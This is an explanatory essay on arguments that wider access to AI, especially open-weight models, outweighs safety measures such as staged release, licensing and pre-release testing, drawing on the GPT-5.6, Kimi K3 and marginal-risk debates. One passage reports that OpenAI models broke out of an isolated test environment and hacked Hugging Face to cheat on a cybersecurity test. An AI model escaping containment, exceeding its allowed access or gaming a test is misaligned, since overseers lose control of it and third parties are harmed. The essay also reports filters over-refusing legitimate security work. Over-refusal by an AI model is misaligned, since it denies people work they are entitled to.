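# Arguments from Democratized Access Against AI Safety Measures

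## What democratizing AI means, and which safety measures it is set against

On June 26, 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest model to date. At the US government's request, it first offered the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. In its announcement, *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected that this kind of process "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders" and others, and said it should not become the norm. The model opened to the public thirteen days after the launch, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models are here, with a trio of options* (2026).

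Companies, developer communities and governments all say they want to "democratize AI," which means making it available to more people. This goal often conflicts with safety measures, which are rules or practices meant to reduce harm from AI, such as testing a model before its release or selling it only to vetted customers. Most of these measures limit someone's access, at least for a while. The stakes on both sides are highest with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

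The GPT-5.6 case involved two different complaints. OpenAI objected that people who needed the model could not get it. Only around 20 organizations had access, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. The critics cited in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) were worried about the government's recent interventions as a whole. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab spoke of "a backdoor licensing regime," and Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, saw "no consistent rules or firm boundaries on state power." Ball's complaint is about who decides and under what rules, so it would stand even if officials approved every customer who applied. People use "democratization" for remedies to both complaints.

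### Four meanings

*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) identifies four ways in which AI companies use the term. The most familiar is the democratization of use, which means making a technology easier for many people to use, as when people talked of democratizing 3D printers in the early 2010s. Microsoft meant this when it promised to take AI "from the ivory towers and make it accessible to all." Lower prices, simpler interfaces and, in some regions, better internet connections help more people use AI.

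Democratizing AI development means that more people help design and build AI. Sharing models is one way to do this, but companies and governments can also provide computing power, training or help with organizing the work. More than 1,000 volunteers spent a year building BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. The start-up Hugging Face coordinated the project, and the French government funded it.

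Democratizing profits means spreading the money made from AI, through taxes, philanthropy or a device such as the Windfall Clause. A firm that adopted this proposed pledge would have to give away a meaningful share of its profits in any year when they exceeded, for example, one percent of the world's economic output. Democratizing governance means spreading influence over whether, how and by whom AI may be built, used and shared. Legislation, public hearings and citizens' assemblies chosen by lottery can all do this.

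These aims can diverge. A cheap subscription spreads use while the profits go to one firm. Benefits can also spread without use. Seger and colleagues give the example of a drug-discovery system that could also be used to find new toxins. A few designated researchers could run it under controls, and everyone could still get the medicines. The most serious conflict is between governance and access. A public may prefer to restrict certain systems, as publics already restrict some medicines and laboratories that handle hazards, and a government that follows its wishes must then limit use or development.

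Publishing a model can also conflict with democratizing decisions about it. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, defended his company's decision to publish its image generator by warning against "a centralised, unelected entity" in control of the most powerful technology in the world. Publication did spread control over that model, but one company made the decision to publish, and Seger and colleagues point out that Mostaque was not addressing who should make it. Seger (2024), in *What Do We Mean When We Talk About "AI Democratization"?*, treats open-sourcing as a small part of democratization, because a company can share a model without open-sourcing it, it can widen development without sharing a model at all, and development is only one of the four things to democratize.

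### How researchers use the word

Researchers mostly use "democratization" to mean access. For *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research*, Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2024) searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of papers on language processing, and the proceedings of three leading machine-learning conferences for every sentence containing the letters "democra." The search covered papers up to November 24, 2023, and found 4,203 excerpts. They removed irrelevant hits, such as names of organizations and sample tweets, first by software and then by hand, which left 916 excerpts from 506 papers. Two of the researchers labeled the first 300 independently, settled their differences and then labeled the rest.

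Democratization was a theme in 213 papers, compared with 67 that treated something as necessary or good for democracy and 58 that described a danger to it. The democratization papers associated the word with access, ease of use and lower cost, while papers that mentioned democracy in other connections linked it to debate, deliberation and collective decisions. So researchers in the field know the political idea but mostly leave it aside when they write "democratize." Of the democratization papers, 59 percent did not specify what would bring democratization about, and 75 percent gave no goal for it. The goals stated most often were access and use without expertise.

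The missing goals are somewhat less damning than they sound. About three quarters of papers that mention democracy do so exactly once, and most mentions fall in an abstract, introduction or conclusion, where passing phrases are common. A single author also coded the causes and goals. The sample consists of researchers, whereas executives and politicians do much of the arguing over safety rules. Still, the counts are hard to dismiss as evidence of how people in the technical field talk.

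Both papers recommend the plain word "access" when a speaker means only access. Democratized access means making AI available for more people to use or build on. It is distinct from democratic governance of AI, which means public influence, through elections, law or deliberation, over how companies build, release and use AI.

### What the measures take, and from whom

Seven kinds of safety measure are at issue, and the cost of each falls on different people.

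| Measure | How it works | What it takes, and from whom |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release testing | The developer or an outside evaluator probes a model for dangerous abilities before launch | Time and money from the developer; a period of use from everyone else |
| Staged release | The developer opens the model to larger and larger groups | Waiting time from those at the back of the line |
| Usage filters | Software screens requests and answers and blocks some | Particular answers from users, some of whom had harmless reasons to ask |
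| Vetted access | The developer or the state checks a customer's identity or purpose | The capability from those who fail or never apply; some privacy from those who pass |
| Licensing | The state requires a permit to build, release or use certain models | From developers, the freedom to act on their own judgment; from users, any model without a permit |
| Liability | The law makes a developer pay for harm that its model helps to cause | Money from the developer; nothing directly from users, though a cautious firm may hold a model back |
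| Export controls | The state bars supply to foreign countries or customers | The model from foreigners; sales from the developer |

Developers tend to combine these measures. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of GPU time to run automated attacks on its own safeguards, then released the model in stages, starting with trusted partners. It also used filters to check the model's output as it appears. In higher-risk cases, the system can pause an answer while a larger model reviews the conversation, and withhold the answer if the conversation fails the review. OpenAI conceded that these filters would sometimes block legitimate work, because defensive and offensive security research can look alike at the start. Refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal.

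Export controls are blunter. Earlier that June, Roytburg and Nolan report, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two of its top models, and foreign customers could not regain it by passing a check or waiting their turn.

How much access a safety measure takes away also depends on how long it lasts. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, a limited set of organizations got it first and paying customers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that the model was the company's first to cross its own "critical" threshold for cybersecurity capability, and that the head start was meant to give businesses time to address vulnerabilities. An objection that is strong against a permanent ban may be very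 weak against a delay that short. But a delay can last indefinitely if officials publish no criteria and hear no appeals, because the firms and customers left out have no way to make them end it.

### From closed service to open weights

The safety measures a developer can still apply after launch depend on how it releases the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment with more than 100 expert contributors, describes seven levels of access. At the most restricted level, nobody outside the company can interact with the model. The next level is hosted access through a single application, followed by a programming interface that lets outsiders build the model into their own products, and then an interface that also lets customers fine-tune the model, or train it further for their own needs. At all four of these levels the model is closed, meaning that users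 can't obtain its weights, the learned numbers that produce its answers.

When a model's weights are open, anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines, as with Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. The last two steps add the training data and code, first with restrictions on use and then with none. Most open-weight models are therefore less open than open-source software, whose readable source code anyone may use, study, change and redistribute. The steps also differ in what they democratize. A subscriber can use the model, while someone with the weights can also take on a good part of its development, because they can run it privately, study its insides or adapt it to a minority language that its developer ignored.

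The operator of a closed service can monitor for misuse, cap a customer's usage, suspend accounts, fix a flaw for all users at once or withdraw the model. But Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that fine-tuning can override safeguards even in a hosted model. A model can also become more widely available than its developer intended. Seger and colleagues recount that Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers and others it approved case by case, but the weights leaked within a week.

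Nearly all of these powers end once the weights are public. The developer can issue a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual users but does little to stop a determined person who already has one. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) write in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that there is no "undo" function. Fingerprints in the weights may help to trace a modified version to its source, though they are harder to maintain than in a closed service. The model keeps its training to refuse harmful requests, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes such safeguards as relatively easy to remove. It is also unclear who should be liable for harm done with a model that a stranger has altered.

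The developer therefore has to act before release. Removing hazardous material from the training data seems to be among the most durable steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as ten times as effective against hostile retraining as defenses added later, though it may reduce useful abilities. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that a user can still supply the missing information while running the model.

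A developer can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are public, so even a developer that intends to publish has reason to go slowly. The Chinese company Z.AI gave access to GLM-5.3 first to vetted security partners and then to a broader group through an API, and published the weights only after safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues present this release as an example, though three of them work for Z.AI. It does show that vetted access and open weights can be stages of the same release.

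### The three arguments in bare form

Opponents of these measures draw on three families of argument. The argument from access runs:

1. AI does more good, and leaves less power in few hands, when more people can use it and build on it.
2. The measure keeps people from using it or building on it.
3. The harm that the measure prevents is smaller than the good that it blocks.
4. So the measure should go.

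Speakers often leave out the third premise, but the conclusion does not follow without it. It is also the premise that needs evidence about a particular model and safety measure.

The anti-paternalist argument needs no such weighing:

1. Nobody should restrict competent adults for their own good.
2. The measure restricts competent adults for their own good.
3. So nobody should impose it.

This argument depends mainly on its second premise. The premise fits a filter that withholds medical information to protect the person asking, but not one that stops the same person from breaking into a hospital's network, because that filter is meant to protect other people.

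Anti-credentialism is about who gets to choose:

1. Qualifications and institutional standing should not decide who may use a technology or judge its risks.
2. The measure lets them decide.
3. So the measure should go, or should admit people on some other ground.

This kind of argument is relevant to vetted access and licensing, but hardly at all to liability. Seger quotes Mostaque's remark that nobody but the Vietnamese knows what is best for people in Vietnam. That remark is an argument of this kind, though it rests on a claim about knowledge and could be wrong about particular risks.

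Many who make these arguments stand to gain from them. OpenAI charges for every use of the model it wanted to release more widely. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI runs on, signed a July 2026 letter against premature restrictions on open weights. A closed developer could likewise profit from a ban on open weights. A financial interest doesn't make a firm wrong when it claims that a rule blocks more good than harm, or that certain weights are dangerous.

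A speaker's interests matter when a premise depends on trusting the speaker. For example, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol stayed below the company's "critical" threshold, but OpenAI both set the threshold and reported the result, so an outside check would be valuable. The claim that nobody can recall published weights doesn't depend on such trust, and is equally true whether it comes from a company that sells closed models or from one that gives its weights away.

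## The argument that open models spread power

The argument from access rests partly on the claim that wider access leaves less power in few hands. Supporters of open weights have built a separate argument on that claim:

1. Capable AI gives economic and political power to whoever controls it.
2. A few firms control the best closed models, and they can raise prices, turn customers away or withdraw a model.
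3. Anyone who has a model's weights can run and adapt it without the developer's permission.
4. So publishing weights moves power from those firms to many other people.
5. So a rule that limits publication keeps power concentrated.

The move from step 3 to step 4 needs the most support. People who are allowed to run a model but lack the hardware have gained little, while those who own the hardware may have gained a lot.

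### From OpenAI to Llama

OpenAI at first favored openness. In December 2015 its founders wrote that AI should be spread as broadly and evenly as possible. In 2019, though, the company initially withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared abuse. By February 2023 it wrote that "we were wrong in our original thinking about openness," according to an essay from Chatham House, a London policy institute. The French start-up Mistral changed its policy faster. It launched in mid-2023 as an open-source lab but kept its Mistral Large model closed early the next year.

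Other companies took up the argument in the meantime. In 2022 Stability AI published Stable Diffusion, the image generator that Mostaque defended as a check on centralized control. Meta followed in 2023 with its Llama language models, under terms that limited their reuse. That October, Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, gathered signatures for a statement on AI safety and openness. The signers rejected the idea that only tight proprietary control could prevent large-scale harm, and warned that hasty regulation could concentrate power. In July 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in an essay that open models would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced.

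These reversals show how much the supply of open models depends on decisions by a few companies. They don't refute the argument, since a developer may honestly conclude that its newer models are too dangerous to publish. The Chatham House essay, which treats decentralized AI as a policy goal comparable to antitrust, also calls for public investment in models and computing power. It concedes that creating new models is prohibitively expensive, and presents adapting existing ones as the main opportunity for smaller companies.

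### Howard's case against licensing

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, made the strongest early version of the argument. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) responded to a white paper, *Frontier AI Regulation*, many of whose authors had ties to OpenAI or Google. *Frontier AI Regulation* proposed safety standards for frontier models and raised the possibility of requiring licenses to deploy or even develop them.

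Howard argues that such a model is a general-purpose device, like a computer or a pen. Nobody can guarantee that it will never do harm, because whoever has it can use it for any purpose. A regulator who insists on a guarantee therefore has to stop the public from having the model itself and let them use it only through a narrow service such as ChatGPT. But the firm licensed to develop the model still has the raw version. Its staff can fine-tune it, study its insides, run it without filters, and use it to build the next model faster than any outsider could.

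He then asks what would happen if AI became as powerful as the white paper warned. Companies and governments without the raw models could not compete. Some would train their own, which Howard thinks would cost around $100 million, and others would steal the weights through blackmail or bribery. People who wanted power would seek jobs at the licensed firms or in the agency that issued the licenses, which he thinks might become the most powerful group in the world. The firms could also become more powerful than any state. Howard believes that power gaps of this size have historically led to violence and subjection. He also doubts that governments could enforce the limits without monitoring personal computers.

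The argument is hard to dismiss because Howard accepts his opponents' main premise, that AI could become enormously powerful. He says that if progress stalls, licensing will be unnecessary and somewhat anticompetitive, but society can live with that. He argues that licensing becomes dangerous if AI does become that powerful, which is the scenario its supporters designed it for.

Howard would regulate how people use models. He would make people liable for harm they do with AI, require them to disclose when they connect it to sensitive infrastructure, and put safeguards on hazardous equipment such as DNA printers. Society, using open models, would do much of the defending.

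The premise Howard accepts also weakens his argument, because a model that would let a company outgrow a state would also greatly help a criminal group, and publishing it would give it to both. Howard replies that most people "are not Bad Guys" and would have the same tools, but that helps only if defense can keep up with attack. He also thought there was time to wait, citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1 percent. That forecast now looks like a much weaker reason to wait than it did in 2023.

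Howard also claims that developing a model cannot be harmful because models do nothing until someone uses them. An incident in July 2026 is evidence against this. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that OpenAI models, one of them still unreleased, broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Howard could answer that a test is a kind of use, but a law about products and applications would have applied too late to prevent the hack.

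The same incident supports his point about the gap between insiders and outsiders. OpenAI had switched off safeguards for the test, so its staff had a stronger and less restricted model than any customer could get. This happened in a country with no licensing law for frontier models. A license requirement might widen the gap, but firms can create it without one by keeping their best models to themselves.

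### Kimi K3 and the reaction in Washington

When Howard wrote, the best open models were about as good as the cheaper, second-tier commercial ones. On July 16, 2026, the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3. In the company's own tests, K3 generally did better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but worse than Claude Fable 5, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. At first K3 was available only through Moonshot, which ran short of computing power and stopped taking new subscribers within days. The company promised to publish the weights by July 27.

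Officials in Washington soon began to discuss limits on Chinese open models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported on July 20 that they had considered several the year before. One option was for the Commerce Department to put Chinese labs on its Entity List, which would effectively cut off American access without a license. Another was for the White House to let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation had blocked these plans, but some of those officials had since left the government.

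Later that week, senior officials accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. They also said they supported open weights in general, as Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported. Moonshot denied the accusation, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta*. Uren doubted that distillation fully explained K3's quality, and so did Dean Ball, who by then worked for OpenAI.

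The industry answered on July 24 with a letter led by Nvidia and Microsoft. Shepard (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that the companies did not mention China or Moonshot. Three days later, Moonshot published the weights as promised and gave reasons similar to the letter's. It said that open weights make frontier AI easier to obtain and give users more control over their data, and that a technology this consequential grows best in an open and varied ecosystem. 李 (2026) reported these reasons in *月之暗面全栈开源Kimi K3，引爆全球开发者社区，登顶“抱抱脸”平台趋势榜榜首* for the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily.

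### What the letter argues

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) compares open models to open-source software, then argues that American leadership depends on how widely the country uses AI, not on who has the single best model. Much of its case depends on this claim, because a government that cared only about having the best model would have less reason to want anyone to publish one.

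Proponents also argue that open weights spread the use of advanced AI, because start-ups, universities and public institutions can build on an advanced model without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task. Customers also gain control, since they can keep their data on their own machines, adapt a model to their needs and avoid dependence on one supplier. These claims are fairly well founded because they follow almost directly from having the weights.

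The signatories make a more ambitious claim about power. They say open weights create competition among model developers and among suppliers of cloud services, chips and applications, and that this competition keeps the gains of AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands." They give no figures to support this. Competition among developers could easily grow while the chip market stayed as concentrated as before.

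The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks." Developers lose control of the weights once they release them, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But the signatories reject prohibition because defenders need models comparable to attackers' and because closed models can also be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms."

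This is a reasonable case against a ban, but it has little force against a requirement to test models before publication, and the signatories themselves praise rigorous evaluation. They also concede that nobody can withdraw a model once it is released, which makes it risky to wait for demonstrated harm. However, Uren reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, so a danger may show up first in a closed model, which its developer can still restrict.

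The signatories ask for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, shared datasets and evaluation tools, and no "premature restrictions" on open models. They also want the government to distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful copying.

The original version of NVIDIA's letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, had 25 signatories. None of them sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Google and OpenAI, which do, signed over the following weekend. The total had reached 235 by August 2, according to Willison's (2026) *Open letters about AI development*. Microsoft's later version has more than 270 names. But the signatories only ask the government to leave publication alone. They don't commit to publishing anything themselves, so OpenAI and Google could sign and keep their best models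 closed.

### Amodei's reply

Anthropic did not sign the letter. In a July 27 statement, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good." He agreed with the letter that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. But he disputed that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely and wanted tests to settle it.

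Amodei also worries about concentrated power, but mainly in the hands of governments. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian state will build stronger models than the United States and use them to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. He argues that this danger does not depend on whether the state publishes its weights, since the worst model might be one it trains in secret for its army. His second concern is that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will have serious alignment problems. He thinks open weights can add to this second risk, but that banning American businesses from using them would still achieve nothing, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

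He proposes three other measures:

- The United States should stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling.
- It should act against industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese labs build better models than their chips would otherwise allow.
- All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to undergo safety testing before release. Less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

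The testing rule formally treats open and closed models alike, but a failed test could hurt an open developer much more. The developer of a closed model can respond with filters, monitoring or vetted access, none of which can be enforced once a model's weights are published. Amodei does not say what should happen to a model that fails. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (Just Security, 2026) suggests that access to the market could depend on passing. That would amount to a ban on some open models, though one based on evidence about the particular model. Amodei admits that testing would have to be global to work and would need China's cooperation.

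The other two measures would affect open models indirectly. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that he sees "a huge overlap between the best open-source models and the best Chinese models" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Anything that slows Chinese labs is therefore likely to leave Americans with weaker open models, whatever its purpose. Amodei could accept that result, since he considers a lead over authoritarian states more important, but it would hurt the people whom the letter's signatories want to help.

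By early August the White House had a framework under which companies could voluntarily submit closed models for review before release. Axios reported that the framework explicitly left open models unrestricted once their developers had released them. The question of Chinese models remained unsettled.

### Who can run a published model

Kimi K3 is a good test of whether publication spreads power because it was very capable and the largest open-weight model to date. Its size is also the first obstacle to running it. In *What Kimi K3 Costs to Run*, Dugan (2026) calculated that the weights alone need 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than any single chip has. The practical minimum is eight recent data-center chips, which cost about $27,800 a month to rent. Dugan works for DigitalOcean, which rents out such chips, sells access to K3 and signed the letter, but the arithmetic is easy to check.

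Moonshot charged $15 for every million tokens (roughly, word fragments) of output. At that price, $27,800 buys about 1.85 billion tokens a month, or about 700 every second. A heavy user might need 50 million a month, which would cost $750. Renting the hardware for that one user would cost almost forty times as much. An organization begins to save money by running its own copy when it has about forty such users, although these figures leave out the wages of the engineers who keep it running.

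A university or a large company could therefore afford to be independent of Moonshot, while an individual or a small firm would normally buy access from a host. Smaller open models run on far cheaper machines but lack the frontier abilities that step 1 of the argument is about.

Step 3 is also not quite true for hosts. Moonshot's license requires any company that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in yearly revenue to sign a separate agreement before it uses K3 commercially. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* says that almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds this threshold, and that Moonshot will probably get a share of the revenue. Companies and researchers can still run K3 internally for free, but the businesses through which most people would reach the model need Moonshot's permission. These agreements also give the US government a way to restrict access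 to K3, because it can forbid a deal with a Chinese company more easily than a download.

The license may also limit price competition. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, reports that seven providers offered K3 on the marketplace OpenRouter on the day of the release, and most charged the same as Moonshot. The competition among hosts that the letter's signatories predicted had not yet lowered the price, though one day is too short to judge a market.

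The effect on the closed labs is clearer, because open models give their customers an alternative. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that K3 came close to the American frontier at a fraction of the cost, and US companies were already turning to Chinese models because they were cheaper. Customers with an alternative can bargain even if they never use it, and they can switch to it when a supplier refuses a request. After the July break-in, Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with closed frontier models, but their guardrails blocked the work, so it ran a Chinese open model on its own hardware.

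That is a real transfer of power. A ban on open weights would reverse it, but a short delay for testing would not. Moonshot itself offered K3 only through its own service for eleven days before publishing the weights, and the model put pressure on American labs from the first day.

### Who supplies the chips and tools

In their 2023 paper *Open (For Business)*, David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued that even very open AI systems depend on computing power and development tools from a handful of large companies, so openness alone does not reduce those companies' power and can even increase it.

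K3's release fits this description well. Moonshot lacked the hardware to serve everyone who wanted the model. Chan told Scientific American that by publishing the weights, "you basically unlock all that extra compute capacity" that other companies have built. The release extended Moonshot's reach and gave those companies a product to sell.

*Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (Atkinson, 2025) makes a similar case about tools. Meta gives away PyTorch, a framework for building AI models, and Zuckerberg told investors in 2023 that its position as an industry standard had been very valuable to Meta because outside work fits easily into the company's products. Atkinson, a former lawyer for the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes open models, argues that openness should not exempt developers from copyright, privacy and other law. He argues in part that open models have not broken up the market, citing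 figures that give three companies about 63 percent of cloud services and three chatbots about 87 percent of the chatbot market. He adds that established firms have often used open software against each other, as IBM did when it backed Linux against Microsoft. Google's Android is also open, and it shares almost the entire mobile market with Apple's iOS.

Atkinson's evidence shows that the market has stayed concentrated after the release of open models, but it can't show how concentrated the market would be without them. He also points to the rise in the market value of Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta between late 2022 and November 2025, but those companies earn money from many things besides AI models, and the figures predate K3. His case is strongest against the claim that open models will break up the industry by themselves. Everything he reports is compatible with the milder claim that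 open models limit what closed labs can charge.

Who gains from open models also helps explain who supports them. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes that Nvidia benefits from every additional model that creates demand for its chips. Artzi's *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026) adds that Nvidia is safer when many developers share the market and none is strong enough to design its own chips. Nvidia thus has a reason to want power spread among model developers but none to want it spread among chipmakers. Many other signatories host models, build products on them or invest in companies that do.

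Anthropic has the opposite interest. It sells closed models, and K3 competes with them at a lower price. Two of Amodei's three measures would also hold back Chinese rivals. He acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but said this had never been his goal. David Sacks, a White House adviser, was among those who accused the company of using safety to defend its business.

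Artzi is a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind and relies on open models for his academic research. He thinks both camps avoid asking who will pay for the next model. Volunteers can write open-source software in their own time, but training a large model requires expensive hardware and energy. If Moonshot did rely on distillation, the closed labs covered part of the cost of K3, and a world with only open models would have to find that money somewhere else.

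Some of the money may come from the Chinese state, though Artzi stresses that it is hard to know how much the labs depend on subsidies. State support would make the supply of open weights depend on Chinese government policy. Uren reported in July that the government was considering export restrictions that could cover open-weight models. He doubted that officials would long tolerate the release of ever stronger models whose safeguards are easy to remove. New restrictions could stop Moonshot from publishing a successor to K3, although K3 itself could not be recalled.

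## The argument that open release adds little danger

A published model is available to people who want to do harm as well as to start-ups and universities. Supporters of open release often answer that those people already have search engines, older open models and closed models whose filters can be bypassed, so one more set of weights makes little difference. This is a claim about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what is already possible with existing tools and information. If it is true, limiting publication prevents little harm. The argument from access depends on this premise, but people who make the argument often leave it out.

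The claim that open release adds little danger has held up well for some harms and badly for others. Much of the disagreement arises because people compare the new model with different things.

### A false alarm in 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI gave an early and prominent warning that publishing a language model could cause serious harm. It released only the smallest version of GPT-2 because it worried about misleading news stories, impersonation and automated spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it wrote that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two graduate students had already published their own copy of the full model in August, so OpenAI's last three months of waiting gave little protection.

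No wave of fake text from GPT-2 followed its release. The alarm about that model was false, and opponents of restrictions can fairly count it against later warnings. But it is weaker evidence about stronger models, because most of GPT-2's stories became incoherent within a few paragraphs. Some of the misuse OpenAI feared did appear years later, and the company has reported that people used ChatGPT to write phishing messages and material for influence campaigns.

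The mistake also did little damage, since it only delayed access to a fairly harmless model by nine months, whereas nobody could have undone the release of a dangerous one.

### The six steps of the marginal-risk framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a way to test such predictions. Several of the 25 authors worked for organizations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, but people on either side can use the method. It asks an analyst to take six steps for each kind of misuse:

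1. Identify the threat: who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Estimate the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the defenses that already exist, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open models add risk beyond this starting point.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk, including with new defenses.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

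The authors examined two cases. The first was the automated search for flaws in software. Hackers and states already had tools for this, and defenders could use the same tools, protect their systems in layers and pay outsiders to report flaws. The authors knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models, and they expected AI to help defenders too. They judged the marginal risk low, assuming that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defense.

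They reached the opposite conclusion in their other case, fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 with older technology. But people could adapt open image models to depict a specific person, and someone with no expertise could then use the adapted model. There were already real victims. They thought it was too late to stop these models from spreading, because many run on a laptop or even a phone. They recommended action against the adapted models and the distribution of the images.

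Kapoor and colleagues also graded seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. Four of the seven, on phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons, offered no evidence of added risk. The other three, on voice-cloning scams and sexual images of adults and children, offered some. They warn that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed. It fails to show that open models add risk, which is easily mistaken for showing that they don't.

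The US government took a similar position in July 2024. The Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) adopted the idea of marginal risk in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a report requested by President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out for future models. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act. Supporters of open weights welcomed the report as a victory, although it left open whether future models should be restricted.

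As the paper proposing it acknowledges, the framework doesn't weigh the benefits of a release against the risk, and it can't account for dangers nobody has thought of. So marginal risk alone, whether low or high, doesn't settle whether to publish a model.

### How the choice of baseline changes the answer

The fourth step requires a starting point, and the choice can determine the result. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 1,000 unskilled people attempt a hazardous task each year, and that ten of them would succeed with the help of a new open model.

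| What the attackers could use otherwise | Successes without the new model (invented) | Successes with it (invented) | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| A closed model with filters | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| An earlier open model | 9 | 10 | 1 |

A critic and the developer can both be right if the critic says that the model makes success five times as likely as web search does and the developer says that it adds one success to the nine that would have happened anyway.

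Later steps also change the numbers. If suppliers of laboratory materials checked their customers and this stopped half of the successful attempts, the model would produce four more successes than web search but only half a success more than the earlier open model. If testers knew only that the new total was between 9 and 15, the increase over the earlier open model could be anything from zero to six.

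Now suppose that eight developers publish models one after another, and each model adds one success to the total before it. The total rises from two to ten. In symbols, if R₀ is the risk before the first release and Rₙ the risk after the nth, then

Rₙ − R₀ = (R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁).

Each term on the right can be small while the sum is large. A rule that blocks any release adding more than two successes would allow all eight models, but a rule that caps the total at six would block the fifth model.

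Which comparison is right depends on who is deciding. A developer whose rivals will publish anyway can't do much about the total danger, so it makes sense for it to consider what its own model adds. A government that can bind all developers should consider the total, because its decision affects all their releases. No government is quite in that position while the strongest open models come from another country, but two or three governments together might be.

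In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), the developers of a new model rate its biological-weapons risk as limited because its contribution is "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline." They may well be right about their model, but they could have reached the same verdict if open models had already become very dangerous, since the baseline would have risen too. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI had already raised this problem in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They advise developers to consider absolute risk as well, because a series of open releases could push capabilities to a high or critical level without any single large step.

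### Biological weapons

Early studies of biological risk from AI mostly measured access to information. In 2023, Gopal and colleagues had volunteers question an altered version of Meta's Llama 2 about a pandemic virus, and warned that future open models could give many people access to such pathogens. Kapoor and colleagues found that the study had not estimated the risk that existed without the model, so it could not show how much the model added beyond what a search engine provides.

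Two studies in 2024 made that comparison. Mouton, Lucas and Guest at the research institute RAND had teams plan a biological attack, some with a language model and some with only the internet. Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI gave similar tasks to 100 biologists and students, half of whom could use GPT-4. Neither study found a statistically significant advantage for those with a model. These were fair results for the models of the time, but the participants only wrote plans and answers and didn't have to make anything work in a laboratory.

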